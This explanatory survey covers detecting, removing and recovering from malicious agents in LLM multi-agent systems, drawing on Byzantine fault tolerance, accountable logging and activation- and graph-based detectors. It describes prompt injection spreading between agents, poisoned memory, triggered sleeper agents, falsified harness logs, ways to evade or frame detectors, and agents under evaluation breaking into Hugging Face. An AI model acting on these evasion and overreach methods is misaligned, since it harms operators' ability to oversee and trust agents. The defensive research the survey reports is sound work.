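# Recovering a multi-agent system from embedded malicious agents: detection, removal without downtime and restoring trust

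## What is an embedded malicious agent, and what does recovery involve?

A multi-agent system is a group of programs that split a task and act on one another's messages. An embedded malicious agent is an accepted member that works against the group's purpose while appearing to take part normally. Recovery means finding that agent, removing it while the others keep working, and restoring the system to a state its operators have reason to trust.

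The problem of embedded malicious agents predates chatbots. Distributed-computing researchers proved its basic limits around 1980, and *Security of Multi-Agent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Owoputi and Ray, 2022) surveyed attacks and defences for systems such as robot teams and sensor networks. Many networks now consist of agents that run on large language models (LLMs), which take instructions in ordinary language, sometimes from anyone who can get text to them. This gives attackers more ways in and makes the distinction less clear between an agent that is malicious and one that has merely read malicious instructions.

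### Agents and the networks they form

An LLM agent is a model that produces text, plus the components around it. Written instructions give the model a role, memory carries notes and results from one task to the next, and tools let it run code, search the web, edit files or send email. Credentials (keys, passwords and permissions) determine which tools the agent can use and on whose behalf. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces how a compromise in one of these components spreads to the others. Recovery depends on where the compromise is, since deleting a poisoned memory doesn't disable a stolen key.

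*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of LLM networks, requires a multi-agent system to have at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared state, group decisions or delegated actions. Two participants can run on the same model, but a planner, a critic and a checker inside a single participant don't count separately.

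The topology of a network is the graph of which agents can send messages to which. In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next, so an early error reaches every later agent. In a star, the outer agents exchange messages only with a hub, which is usually an orchestrator, the agent or program that assigns work and combines the results. In a fully connected network, every agent receives messages from every other. A malicious hub in a star can send material directly to all the outer agents, but a malicious outer agent has to get its material past the hub.

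In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) analysed an attacker at the hub of a star network, at one of its outer nodes, and in a fully connected network. They used a model of opinion change from the social sciences, in which an agent's opinion after each round is a weighted mix of its starting belief, its current opinion and its neighbours' opinions. If an honest agent gives no weight to its starting belief, and equal weight to its current opinion and that of one neighbour that never changes its opinion, it moves halfway to the neighbour's position after one round, 75 percent of the way after two and 87.5 percent after three. Abedini and colleagues prove that a single agent can dominate a whole network if it is stubborn and influential enough, and their experiments with several families of LLMs fit the model closely. Stubborn honest agents resist the attacker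 better, but a network of agents that never change their opinions has trouble reaching agreement.

*Agent Q-Mix* (2026) measured how much harm one malicious agent can do by replacing one of three agents with an adversary that deliberately gave wrong answers to MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models. Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points in two existing multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen and GPTSwarm, and by 8.57 points in a system where agents debate. With the paper's own method, which learns which messages to pass along, it fell by 2.86 points, from 92.86 to 90.00 percent.

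The harm a faulty agent does depends on how the network is arranged and where the agent sits in it. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), faulty agents lowered accuracy by 23.72 points in chains, 10.54 in flat networks and 5.51 in hierarchies. The paper's explanation is that the agent at the top of a hierarchy sees several versions of the same answer and can discard the odd one. That protection presumably lasts only while the top agent is sound. In *Train Locally, Learn Together*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) swapped single agents for copies without safety training and measured how often the network then complied with harmful requests. The worst agent to swap was the one that combines the others' work in the hierarchy, and the first one in the chain. They also found that a network can behave badly without a malicious member. On StrongReject,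 a set of harmful requests, the unmodified model complied 59.1 percent of the time alone, 81.7 percent when copies of it were arranged in a chain, and 86.7 percent in a hierarchy.

### Five ways for a member to go wrong

"Malicious agent" covers several conditions, and a remedy that works for one can be useless for another.

1. A planted agent gets in because an attacker has it admitted as an ordinary member or takes command of a member already inside. There is nothing in it worth saving. The operators expel it and cancel every credential it held.
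2. An infected agent starts out honest and turns harmful by accepting a message, a memory entry or a tool result that carries hostile content, which it then passes on. Its model may be perfectly sound, so cleaning its memory can be enough, provided that the source of the infection is gone too.
3. A sleeper agent results when someone implants behaviour in its model, memory or workflow that stays dormant until a trigger appears. Owoputi and Ray describe the older version, the logic bomb, which a time, a place or the arrival of a particular agent sets off. Weeks of good conduct are poor evidence that such an agent is clean.
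4. An agent comes to pursue an unsanctioned aim of its own when its training, or the incentives in its task, push it towards a goal that nobody authorised, as when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A fresh copy of the same model under the same incentives may well do the same again.
5. A merely faulty agent gets that way through a breakdown such as stale memory, a broken tool or a change in the model behind it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MeshHeal*, study the persistent form, "gray failure", in which an agent still answers on time and in the right format but has become worse at the work. It needs repair, and afterwards it should come back.

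These five cases can look identical from the outside. A single wrong answer could come from any of them or from a healthy agent, since every LLM makes mistakes. Telling them apart means either tracking the agent's behaviour over time or inspecting its internals, memory and logs.

The cases also overlap, because one planted agent can leave behind a dozen infected ones. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this with a single false claim. One agent states the claim, others use it as context for their own work, and each reuse makes the next easier to justify, until the group settles into a stable false consensus. A detector that looks for outliers is then liable to flag an honest agent that disagrees.

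An attacker can compromise a multi-agent system without controlling any of its agents. Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions an attacker can start from: outside the system with control over some content it reads, at the user interface, inside as a member, or in shared infrastructure such as the message router or the memory store. In one attack they trace, hostile text enters from outside, and honest agents relay it as though it were part of the task until it reaches an agent with permission to run code or send email. Each handoff looks valid to the agent that receives it. Expelling the agent that ran the code would remove only the last agent deceived, not the source of the attack.

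Yang and colleagues list many ways a whole network can fail. Harmful influence can spread and persist after its source has gone. Agents meant to provide independent evidence can collude or rely on the same poisoned source. Votes can go wrong, goals can drift from what the operators authorised, and private information can leak between agents. A low-privilege agent can use the authority of a high-privilege one, and one agent can use up resources the others need. Many studies cover group manipulation and the spread of harmful influence, but Yang and colleagues found little direct work on lasting changes of goal or deliberate exhaustion of shared resources.

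### Why surviving one traitor takes four members

Distributed computing's worst-case model is the Byzantine fault, in which a member may do anything: crash, stay silent, lie, or tell different members different things about the same matter (equivocation). The model does not distinguish malice from malfunction, so a guarantee against Byzantine faults covers all five cases above, as long as the total number of members in those cases stays within the limit.

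The name "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. In one of its examples, a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and one of the three may be a traitor. The commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander ordered a retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. Three members therefore cannot cope with one traitor. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* shows more generally that, with unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to cope with f traitors.

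Twenty years later, Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* gave a short derivation for computers on a network with unpredictable delays. The system has n members, up to f of which may be malicious.

- Malicious members may never reply, so the system has to be able to decide after hearing from n − f of them. A set of that size is a quorum, the number that must agree before a decision counts.
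- Any two quorums have at least n − 2f members in common.
- The f members that stayed silent may have been honest and slow, in which case f of those that did reply may be malicious. Of the common members, then, only n − 3f are certain to be honest.
- Two decisions can be consistent only if at least one honest member took part in both. So n − 3f must be at least 1, which gives n ≥ 3f + 1.

With f = 1, that means four members, say A, B, C and D, and quorums of three. Suppose D is malicious and tries to get two contradictory decisions through by telling some members that the group is revoking a key and others that the group is keeping it. The two decisions need six endorsements, three each, and there are only four members, so at least two members must endorse both. At least one of those is honest, and honest members do not endorse contradictory decisions, so D fails. D also cannot block a decision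 by staying silent, because A, B and C form a quorum without it.

Removing B leaves A, C and D, of which D is malicious. If any two of the three can make a decision, D can agree on one decision with A and a different one with C, and no honest agent belongs to both pairs. If all three must agree, D can block every decision by not responding.

Lamport and colleagues show that if messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, loyal members can agree despite any number of traitors, because a lieutenant can check the commander's actual order. But they assume that members can detect a missing message. On a network where members can't tell a slow member from a silent one, the limit of 3f + 1 still applies, even with signatures.

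LLM networks also strain the bound's other assumptions. The bound requires a known limit on the number of malicious members, but Yang and colleagues point out that the malicious share is not fixed when agents can join or spawn new agents mid-run. Of the 44 evaluations they audited, 42 kept membership constant. The bound also requires that faults not all occur together. Castro and Liskov warned that replication brings little benefit when failures are strongly correlated. Ten agents that share one model and one set of instructions could easily fail together, because text that turns one of them malicious has a fair chance of turning the rest.

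The theorem guarantees that some algorithm for reaching agreement exists, but not that honest LLM agents will find it by talking, or follow it. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of agents to settle on a number that none of them had any reason to prefer. With no malicious member present, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, and adding malicious members mostly made the groups stall. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested 15 honest agents with two malicious ones, fewer than the five the theory would allow. In batches of ten trials, the honest agents agreed anywhere from 0 to 80 percent of the time, depending on settings. Agreement rose to 100 percent when each honest agent's software discarded the two highest and two lowest proposals before the model saw them. Both studies used small models, so stronger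 ones may do better, but for now the guarantee depends on code around the agents enforcing the protocol.

### Four tasks that pull against each other

Recovery involves four tasks: finding the malicious agent, removing it, getting the other agents to agree again, and restoring trust, both in any agent that returns and in whatever the network produced in the meantime. Restoring trust is easy to skip. Yang and colleagues write that "containment is not recovery", because cutting off an agent does not remove its output from other agents' memories or revoke permissions it has already passed to agents it spawned.

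The tasks conflict, mostly over how long to wait before acting. If a system has 100 agents, one of them malicious, and each check wrongly flags 2 percent of honest agents, then acting on the first flag removes about two honest agents per check. Waiting for two flags in a row reduces this to about one honest agent in every 25 pairs of checks, if the errors are independent. But waiting also gives the malicious agent at least one extra round to send messages, write to shared memory and use its credentials. In a network where content spreads from agent to agent, it may infect several others in that round.

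If the network of four above isolates an honest member by mistake, the remaining three include one malicious agent and cannot reach reliable agreement. An attacker who can frame an honest agent may therefore do more damage that way than by lying about the task itself. Correctly removing the malicious agent leaves three honest members, who can still agree but cannot tolerate another malicious agent until a replacement arrives.

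Five measures make these trade-offs comparable. Three of them (detection delay, closure and reintegration delay) follow the definitions in *MeshHeal*, which counts time in tasks. In these definitions, an agent goes bad at task b, the network first isolates it at task c, the agent recovers at task r, and it returns permanently to normal work at task u.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection delay | c − b, the number of tasks between the agent's going bad and its isolation |
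| False isolation | The number, or share, of honest agents that the network isolates by mistake |
| Availability | The share of requests that the network still completes while recovery is under way |
| Closure | The agent stays out of ordinary work at every task from c until r |
| Reintegration delay | u − r, the number of tasks between the agent's recovery and its return to normal work |

Suppose an agent turns malicious at task 100, leaves ordinary work at task 112, recovers at task 300 and returns to ordinary work at task 340. Its detection delay is 12 tasks and its reintegration delay is 40 tasks. Closure holds if the agent does no ordinary work from task 112 through task 299. An agent that the network never isolates has an infinite detection delay, so averaging over only the agents that were caught makes detection look faster than it is.

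These numbers are easiest to get in an experiment, where the experimenters know b because they broke the agent themselves. After a real attack, investigators have to reconstruct b from logs and may get it wrong. The recovery point r is even harder to determine. It is a definite moment when operators restore a faulty agent's model, but a sleeper agent that does good work while its trigger is absent gives no outward sign of whether it has reached r. A planted agent has no r because it can only be replaced by a different agent.

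## When can a network prove that one of its members misbehaved?

A network can isolate an agent on suspicion or on proof. Statistical detectors produce suspicion, an estimate that an agent is probably bad. Proof is evidence that anyone can check without trusting the accuser, and that could not exist if the agent had followed the rules. The difference matters most when malicious agents try to frame an honest one. They can get it isolated by lying if an accusation is enough, but they have to forge a signature if the network requires proof. The drawback of requiring proof is that much of what a malicious agent can do leaves none.

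### How PeerReview builds a case

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes the general method. It works for any network whose members run deterministic programs, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Each member has a private signing key tied to a fixed identity. A few other members serve as its witnesses and hold a reference copy of the program it is supposed to run.

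1. Every member logs each message it sends or receives. Each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and from the hash before it: hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ)). Here H is the hash function, sₖ the entry's number, tₖ its type, cₖ its content, and ‖ joins the pieces together. Altering an old entry changes every hash after it.
2. When A sends B a message, A attaches a signed statement of the log entry's number and hash, called an authenticator. B checks it, logs the receipt and returns an authenticator of its own. Each now holds evidence that the other logged the message.
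3. B forwards A's authenticators to A's witnesses. They ask A for all the log entries between the oldest and the newest, and check that these form one chain containing every hash A has signed. If A keeps one log for B and another for C, no single chain will fit.
4. The witnesses replay the log. They start the reference copy from a saved state, feed it the inputs in A's log and compare the outputs. Any difference proves that A departed from the program.
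5. If A won't hand over its log or acknowledge a message, the witnesses mark it as suspected. Honest members can refuse to deal with A until it responds, and a valid response clears it.
6. The other members fetch the evidence from the witnesses and check it for themselves.

Haeberlen and colleagues call a member "exposed" when someone holds proof that it misbehaved. They guarantee that no honest member is ever exposed or permanently suspected, though a slow connection can put one under temporary suspicion. They also guarantee that if a member breaks the protocol in a way that affects an honest member, even through a chain of other messages, every honest member eventually exposes or permanently suspects the culprit or an accomplice that passed on the effects.

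This second guarantee requires that either the member or at least one of its witnesses is honest. PeerReview promises detection only "eventually", with no limit on the delay, and detection always comes after an honest member has felt the effects. Haeberlen and colleagues accept that this is not enough where a fault does irreversible damage, such as deleting every copy of a file. With the full guarantee, message traffic grows with the square of the number of members, which limits the system to a few hundred members. If the designers tolerate a small chance of missing a fault, traffic grows only logarithmically.

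### Two messages that convict

Suppose a group of agents votes on payment requests, and the rules allow each agent one vote per request. Agent A sends B a signed vote to approve request 17 and sends C a signed vote to reject it. Each vote looks normal to the agent that receives it, but when B shows its copy to C, the two votes together prove that A broke the rule. Anyone with A's public key can check this proof without trusting B or C, because neither can forge A's signature. They also don't need to know whether the payment was a good idea.

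The lieutenants in the Byzantine generals example lacked exactly this kind of evidence.

The wording of the messages matters. If the signed text were just "approve", A could maintain that it was about some other request. If agents may change their votes between rounds, the signed text also has to include the round. And A's key must still be under A's control, because a thief who has the key can sign contradictory votes in A's name. (Operators would want to cancel that key in any case.)

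B might also be working with A and withhold its copy. C can't prove anything as long as the "approve" message has no further effect. But if B acts on the message in a way that affects an honest agent, B's witnesses will audit its log. If the log contains A's signed message, they pass it on to A's witnesses. Otherwise, B can't account for what it did and is exposed. The guarantee therefore covers "the culprit or an accomplice" and not always the culprit.

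### Silence, false reports and legal harm

An agent that sends nothing leaves no signed messages as evidence. PeerReview can only suspect it, since lost or delayed messages look the same. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which the attacker ignores some members and behaves correctly towards the rest. If C complains that it never heard from A, no one else can tell whether A withheld its messages or C received them and is lying. In a network built to tolerate f malicious agents, a lone attacker can therefore ignore up to f honest members, and no one else can distinguish it from an honest agent being framed by f liars.

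Cheng and colleagues prove that no protocol can reliably identify this kind of attacker if members don't know how long a message can take. Where delays have a known limit, their system has every member broadcast a signed list of the votes it received, and a member counts as accused once more than half of the network accuses it. In one of their examples, with 31 members, an attacker can ignore ten honest members without reaching that threshold, but not eleven. At 2 percent message loss, requiring only f + 1 accusers led to false accusations against 91.2 percent of honest members, compared with 0.002 percent under the majority rule. A majority accusation is weaker evidence than two contradictory signatures, because it is reliable only while fewer than half of the members are malicious.

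A network's own records also can't show that a member misreported something outside the network. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The signature is genuine and the station's log is in order, so only a second station or a satellite image could contradict the report. Similarly, if an LLM agent misreports what it read on a website, the network can't prove it unless someone else recorded the page.

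A network also cannot prove an offence that its rules don't contain. If a shared storage system lets members declare how much space they contribute and allows them to declare zero, a freeloader who does so is following the protocol. If the designers set a minimum, declaring zero becomes a provable fault. Setting a minimum works well for storage quotas, but it is much harder to do for an agent told to "review the code carefully".

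### Convicting a third of the network

Voting allows a stronger result than PeerReview's, because if agreement fails, the signed votes are evidence of who misbehaved. In a network of n = 3t + 1 members designed to tolerate t traitors, a decision needs 2t + 1 votes. If two honest members reach contradictory decisions in the same round, those decisions have at least 4t + 2 votes between them. There are only 3t + 1 members, so at least t + 1 of them voted for both. Honest members vote only once per round, so everyone who voted for both is guilty.

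In the earlier network of four, contradictory decisions would therefore convict at least two traitors, whose signatures are on both.

Misbehavior is harder to prove when the contradictory decisions come from different rounds, since honest members may change their votes for good reason. In PBFT, Castro and Liskov's protocol, members report at the end of each round which value they are committed to, and the next leader needs 2t + 1 such reports to justify a change. A completed decision can be reversed only if at least t + 1 members signed a commitment to the old value and then left it out of their reports. Their signatures on the commitment and the report together prove that they misbehaved.

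Whether investigators can recover this evidence depends on seemingly minor differences between protocols. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares variants of several protocols that are equally safe as long as no more than t members are malicious. When PBFT's members sign every message, the records of one honest member are enough to convict t + 1 culprits, provided that no more than 2t members are malicious. Another variant of PBFT sometimes replaces signatures with message authentication codes, which take less computation but rely on a key that sender and receiver share. Because the receiver could have made the code itself, investigators can't convict anyone with that variant, even if they have the records of every honest member. The paper also proves that networks of 2t + 1 members, which are possible when message delays have a known limit, can never guarantee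 more than one conviction. This is consistent with the fact that two quorums of t + 1 may share only one member.

*Polygraph* (Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli, 2021) is an agreement protocol designed for accountability from the start. If fewer than a third of the members are malicious, the honest ones agree. If honest members ever disagree, each of them eventually holds proof that at least a third of the members misbehaved, however many are malicious. The proof doesn't depend on a suspect answering questions, whereas PeerReview can suspect a member forever without proving its guilt if the member doesn't answer. The overhead was low enough that a blockchain using Polygraph on 80 machines across several continents still processed more than 10,000 transactions per second. Civit, Collins and colleagues (2025) have since reduced the communication needed to make other deterministic protocols accountable.

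Two of Polygraph's limits apply to every such protocol. No protocol can guarantee evidence against any culprit before the disagreement happens. None can guarantee proof against more than a third of the members, because a third is enough to cause the disagreement and any other malicious members can stay quiet. These proofs therefore help a network that has already failed. For instance, the remaining members can use them to decide whom to exclude when they restart agreement. If there are too few malicious members to break agreement, the protocol tolerates their misbehavior and may never identify them.

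### Replaying a language model

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes deterministic, verifiable behaviour, and that the behaviour of LLM agents is neither. This is a serious objection to replay, but a much weaker one to proof by contradictory signatures. Convicting A over request 17 took two signatures and a one-vote rule, and the proof would have held even if A had chosen its votes at random. Ordinary code around the model can sign each vote and reject a second one.

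Replay works much less well for LLM agents. An LLM normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, which operators can handle by recording the random seed. But outputs vary even with the randomness turned off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, always choosing the likeliest token, produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs on the same input. Computers round off when they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that this order depends on how many other requests the server is handling at the same time. PeerReview treats any difference from the reference copy as proof of guilt, so applying it to these models would convict honest agents, which is worse than missing some guilty ones.

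Engineers can remove the variation with software that keeps the order of additions fixed. This software reduced the outputs to one, but according to the forum summary *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one task then took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two widely used serving systems, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted this approach. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler and the cache must also behave identically. An operator who rents a model from a commercial provider does not control the order of additions, the scheduler or the cache.

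Karvonen and colleagues instead built a check that tolerates small differences. The verifier uses the same random seed as the agent's provider, feeds the finished text back through a trusted copy of the model, and scores how far each token is from the one the trusted copy would have chosen. Over 98 percent of tokens match exactly. Within 300 tokens, the test distinguished a compressed version of the model from the genuine one almost perfectly. Smaller changes, such as slightly more randomness, were harder to detect when honest servers used different hardware. The test provides strong statistical evidence, but it relies on a threshold and has an error rate, so its result still counts as suspicion rather than proof. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was done correctly, would count as proof, but Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token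 answer would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

Even perfect replay would show only whether the declared model produced this output from this prompt. An infected agent would pass, because a sound model that reads the same poisoned message will produce the same harmful output. A sleeper agent would also pass if the reference copy contains the same implanted behaviour. Replay would catch an agent that secretly runs another model or has someone else writing its messages. For infections, the log is more useful than the replay because it shows where the poisoned text came in.

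### Who writes the log

PeerReview detects members that lie in their own logs by checking those logs against copies that other members hold. Much of what an LLM agent does has no such second copy. When it calls a model, runs a command or edits a file, the only record comes from its harness, the software that runs the agent. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

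Hash chains don't reveal entries that were false when written. Dai and colleagues added a chain to a harness and made the harness falsify its log as it ran, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a chained log exposed all 500 attempts at tampering, but there the tampering came after the entries were written. That log also relied on a shared secret key, so anyone who could check an entry could also have forged it, as with PBFT's authentication codes.

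A second, independent log worked much better. Dai and colleagues recorded the traffic between harness and model, along with processes and file changes, from outside the harness, and compared the two logs mechanically. In the test for which they had fixed all the rules beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and falsely flagged none of 84 clean records. It also revealed a bug in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, which had silently dropped some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. A gap in a log, which would count against a PeerReview member, may therefore be only a bug here. Forked logs are ambiguous too, because users legitimately edit earlier prompts and regenerate answers, as *VCT* (2026) notes.

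Signed messages have a similar weakness, because a lying agent can sign its lies. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) built a benchmark of 926 messages between agents, 712 of them false, with claims such as "the tests passed" or "a person approved this refund". Receivers using A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, accepted all 712 false messages. They accepted between 504 and 712 under models of six deployed protocols, several of which use signatures. Ghosh's own protocol marks a claim as proven only if it comes with a record from someone other than the sender, such as the service that ran the tests. Receivers using it accepted 10 false claims, all of them out of date because a later change had broken the code after the tests passed. Checking a message took about a millisecond. This protection depends on the service that signs the records, and *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026)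 confirms that a compromised signer can supply false claims that pass every check.

### Bad advice is not a provable fault

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) comes closest to a PeerReview for LLM agents. Every agent signs its messages and cites the messages it acted on, and operators register each agent's duties in advance in a form that a program can check. For example, a solver's final answer must match its working. After an incident, the system reruns events without a given message to see whether the harm would still have happened. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent's messages contributed to the harm and the agent broke a duty. To make reruns exact, Du and Chen had to run the models one at a time on an otherwise idle server.

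The system provably never blames an agent that keeps to its duties, even when malicious agents with valid keys try to frame it. In 600 simulated incidents, an attacker arranged to cause harm only if an innocent agent's message was present, which made that message a real cause of the harm. The system cleared the innocent agent and named the attacker every time. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, it blamed nobody, whereas LLM judges named someone in every run, although their instructions allowed them to answer "none". When the experimenters moved 31 percent of the coordination to unrecorded channels, the system missed some of the responsibility but still blamed no innocent agent.

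Du and Chen also prove that protecting innocent agents in this way means some guilty ones escape. A solver can follow all its duties, reason consistently and still get the wrong answer. If honest agents sometimes make such errors, a rule that looks only at an agent's messages and inputs cannot both clear every dutiful agent and catch every harmful mistake, unless it can work out the right answer itself. A malicious adviser can therefore avoid being caught by making only the kinds of mistakes an honest one might make.

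Who is found culpable depends heavily on which duties the operators wrote down. When Du and Chen changed only the duties and kept the facts of each incident the same, the finding changed in 69.8 percent of cases.

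## How well can malicious LLM agents be detected from their behaviour?

When a malicious agent leaves no proof, operators have to act on suspicion. Researchers have built detectors that use the agents' messages, each agent's influence on the final answer, or the models' internal states to estimate how likely an agent is to be malicious. Several caught over 90 percent of attackers in their builders' own tests. But most of those tests used small networks with a far higher share of malicious agents than an operator would expect, and the attackers often made little effort to hide.

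### Reading the messages

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a detector that uses what the agents write and whom they write to. Many later papers use it for comparison.

1. After each round of discussion, software turns every message into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. The software represents the network as a graph. Each agent is a node that carries an embedding of what it has written so far, and each channel is an edge that carries an embedding of the messages that went through it.
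3. A graph neural network adjusts each agent's numbers in light of its incoming messages and the agents that sent them. After several passes, the numbers describe the agent together with its surroundings.
4. A classifier converts these numbers into a probability that the agent is compromised.
5. The system cuts the outgoing channels of every agent it judges risky. Such an agent can still receive messages, but nothing it writes reaches the others.

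Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard's classifier on conversations where they had planted the attackers, so they could label every agent correctly. A version trained on networks of eight agents also worked in networks of up to 80. With 65 agents, it cut the share giving wrong or malicious answers after three rounds from 50.77 to 11.54 percent. But when the attack came through tool results and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, that share was 3 to 8 percentage points higher with G-Safeguard than without it, in all four topologies. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some agents are compromised by the time the detector finds an attacker, because it relies on messages that agents have already exchanged.

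Real operators rarely have a collection of labelled attacks to train on. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, trained a detector on normal conversations only. For each agent it combines the embedding of the agent's own response with those of its neighbours and the average for the whole network. To imitate attackers during training, it adds random noise to some agents' embeddings. It then learns representations that place normal agents close together and noisy ones far away. In use, agent i gets the score

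s(i) = −(1/N) Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

where N is the number of agents, zᵢ is the learned representation of agent i, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. The less an agent resembles the rest, the higher its score. BlindGuard flags the three agents with the highest scores and cuts their channels in both directions.

The method flags three agents because Miao and colleagues had compromised exactly three, a number an operator wouldn't know. The same rule would remove three honest agents from a healthy network and leave at least two attackers in a network with five. The score also assumes that most agents are still honest, which stops being true if an infection spreads far enough.

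Miao and colleagues report results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious agent scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 50 percent. G-Safeguard, which learns from labelled examples, reached 94 to 100 percent on the kinds of attack in its training data, against 60 to 94 percent for BlindGuard, which doesn't use labels. When they trained G-Safeguard on hostile instructions and tested it on poisoned memories, its AUC fell to between 60 and 64 percent, while BlindGuard's was 73 to 79 percent. Labelled examples therefore help much less when the attacker tries something new.

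### Tracing the answer back to its sources

*Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores each agent by its contribution to the group's final answer, because a harmful message may look ordinary and a strange one does no harm if nobody acts on it.

1. They treat an agent in round one and the same agent in round two as separate nodes. Messages then run only forwards in time, and the graph has no loops.
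2. A separate LLM compares each message with what its receiver wrote next. It gives the message +1 if the receiver took it up, 0 if it had little effect, and −1 if the receiver contradicted it.
3. In the last round, an agent gets +1 if its answer matches the group's final answer and −1 if it doesn't.
4. The scores then travel backwards: Score(i) = (1/kᵢ) Σⱼ gᵢⱼ · Score(j). Here kᵢ is the number of nodes that received messages from i, and gᵢⱼ is the mark from step 2.
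5. Each agent's scores are averaged over the rounds in which it took part. The system flags an agent whose average differs from the other agents' averages by at least 1.5, taking the mean of those differences.

Suppose four honest agents score 0.9 and an attacker scores −0.8. The attacker's mean difference from the other agents is 1.7, so the system flags it. Each honest agent differs by 1.7 from the attacker and by 0 from the other three, a mean of about 0.43, so the system does not flag it. If two of the five agents are attackers, both scoring −0.8, each differs by 1.7 from the three honest agents and by 0 from the other attacker. The mean is then 1.275, and the system flags neither. Because scores can only lie between −1 and +1, two attackers with equal scores in a group of five reach the threshold only if they are at one extreme and every honest agent is at the other.

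The method measures influence and has no access to the right answer. An attacker scores very low if its attack fails, because the other agents contradicted it, and very high if the attack succeeds, so the rule flags both extremes. An honest agent that alone knew the right answer and persuaded the others could produce much the same pattern.

Wu and colleagues tested their method in networks of five agents, some with two additional evaluators, all running on GPT-4o. It detected the attacker in 91 to 95 percent of cases on average, compared with 87 to 91 percent for G-Safeguard. The gap was widest when malicious messages closely resembled honest ones, at about 95 percent against 82 percent. Changing the topology and the attack during the test hardly affected Wu's method, while G-Safeguard fell to about 84 percent. Much of this advantage comes from the backward step, since detection dropped to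 about 86 percent with direct marks alone. But the scores are available only after the group has settled on an answer, so they can help correct the answer to an exam question but can't stop a payment the agents have already sent.

### Looking inside the model

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, July 2026) presents *AcMAS*, a detector that reads agents' activations and ignores the text of their messages. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while it produces text. An agent's messages can look harmless even when its activations already differ from those of a healthy agent.

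1. The operators run the network without attackers. For each response, AcMAS records the activations of the model's last layer at the last token, scales them to length one, and averages the results over all responses. This average is the normal prototype, μ.
2. For a new response with activations h, it computes the divergence δ = 1 − cos(h, μ), which is 0 when the two point in the same direction.
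3. It flags the agent if δ is above 0.12. Xu and colleagues chose this threshold with the help of labelled attacks, so the method doesn't do entirely without them.

The AcMAS detector doesn't need to know the network's topology. In a synchronous network, where agents act in fixed rounds, it updates the prototype after each round, giving 70 percent of the weight to the old prototype and 30 percent to the agents it has just judged normal. In an asynchronous network, where each agent acts when a task reaches it, the prototype stays fixed.

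Xu and colleagues compared AcMAS with the graph-based detectors on disguised hostile instructions, manipulated tool results and poisoned memories, with up to 40 percent of the agents compromised. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged agents that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious agents that are flagged). The agents ran on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. In each cell, the first number is for synchronous networks and the second is for asynchronous ones.

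| Attack and test data | AcMAS | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised instructions, commonsense questions (CSQA) | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.74 / 0.46 | 0.58 / 0.35 |
| Disguised instructions, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.71 / 0.44 | 0.56 / 0.33 |
| Manipulated tool results (InjecAgent) | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.31 |
| Poisoned memory (PoisonRAG) | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.72 / 0.43 | 0.57 / 0.33 |
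| Poisoned memory, multi-step questions (HotPotQA) | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.55 / 0.32 |

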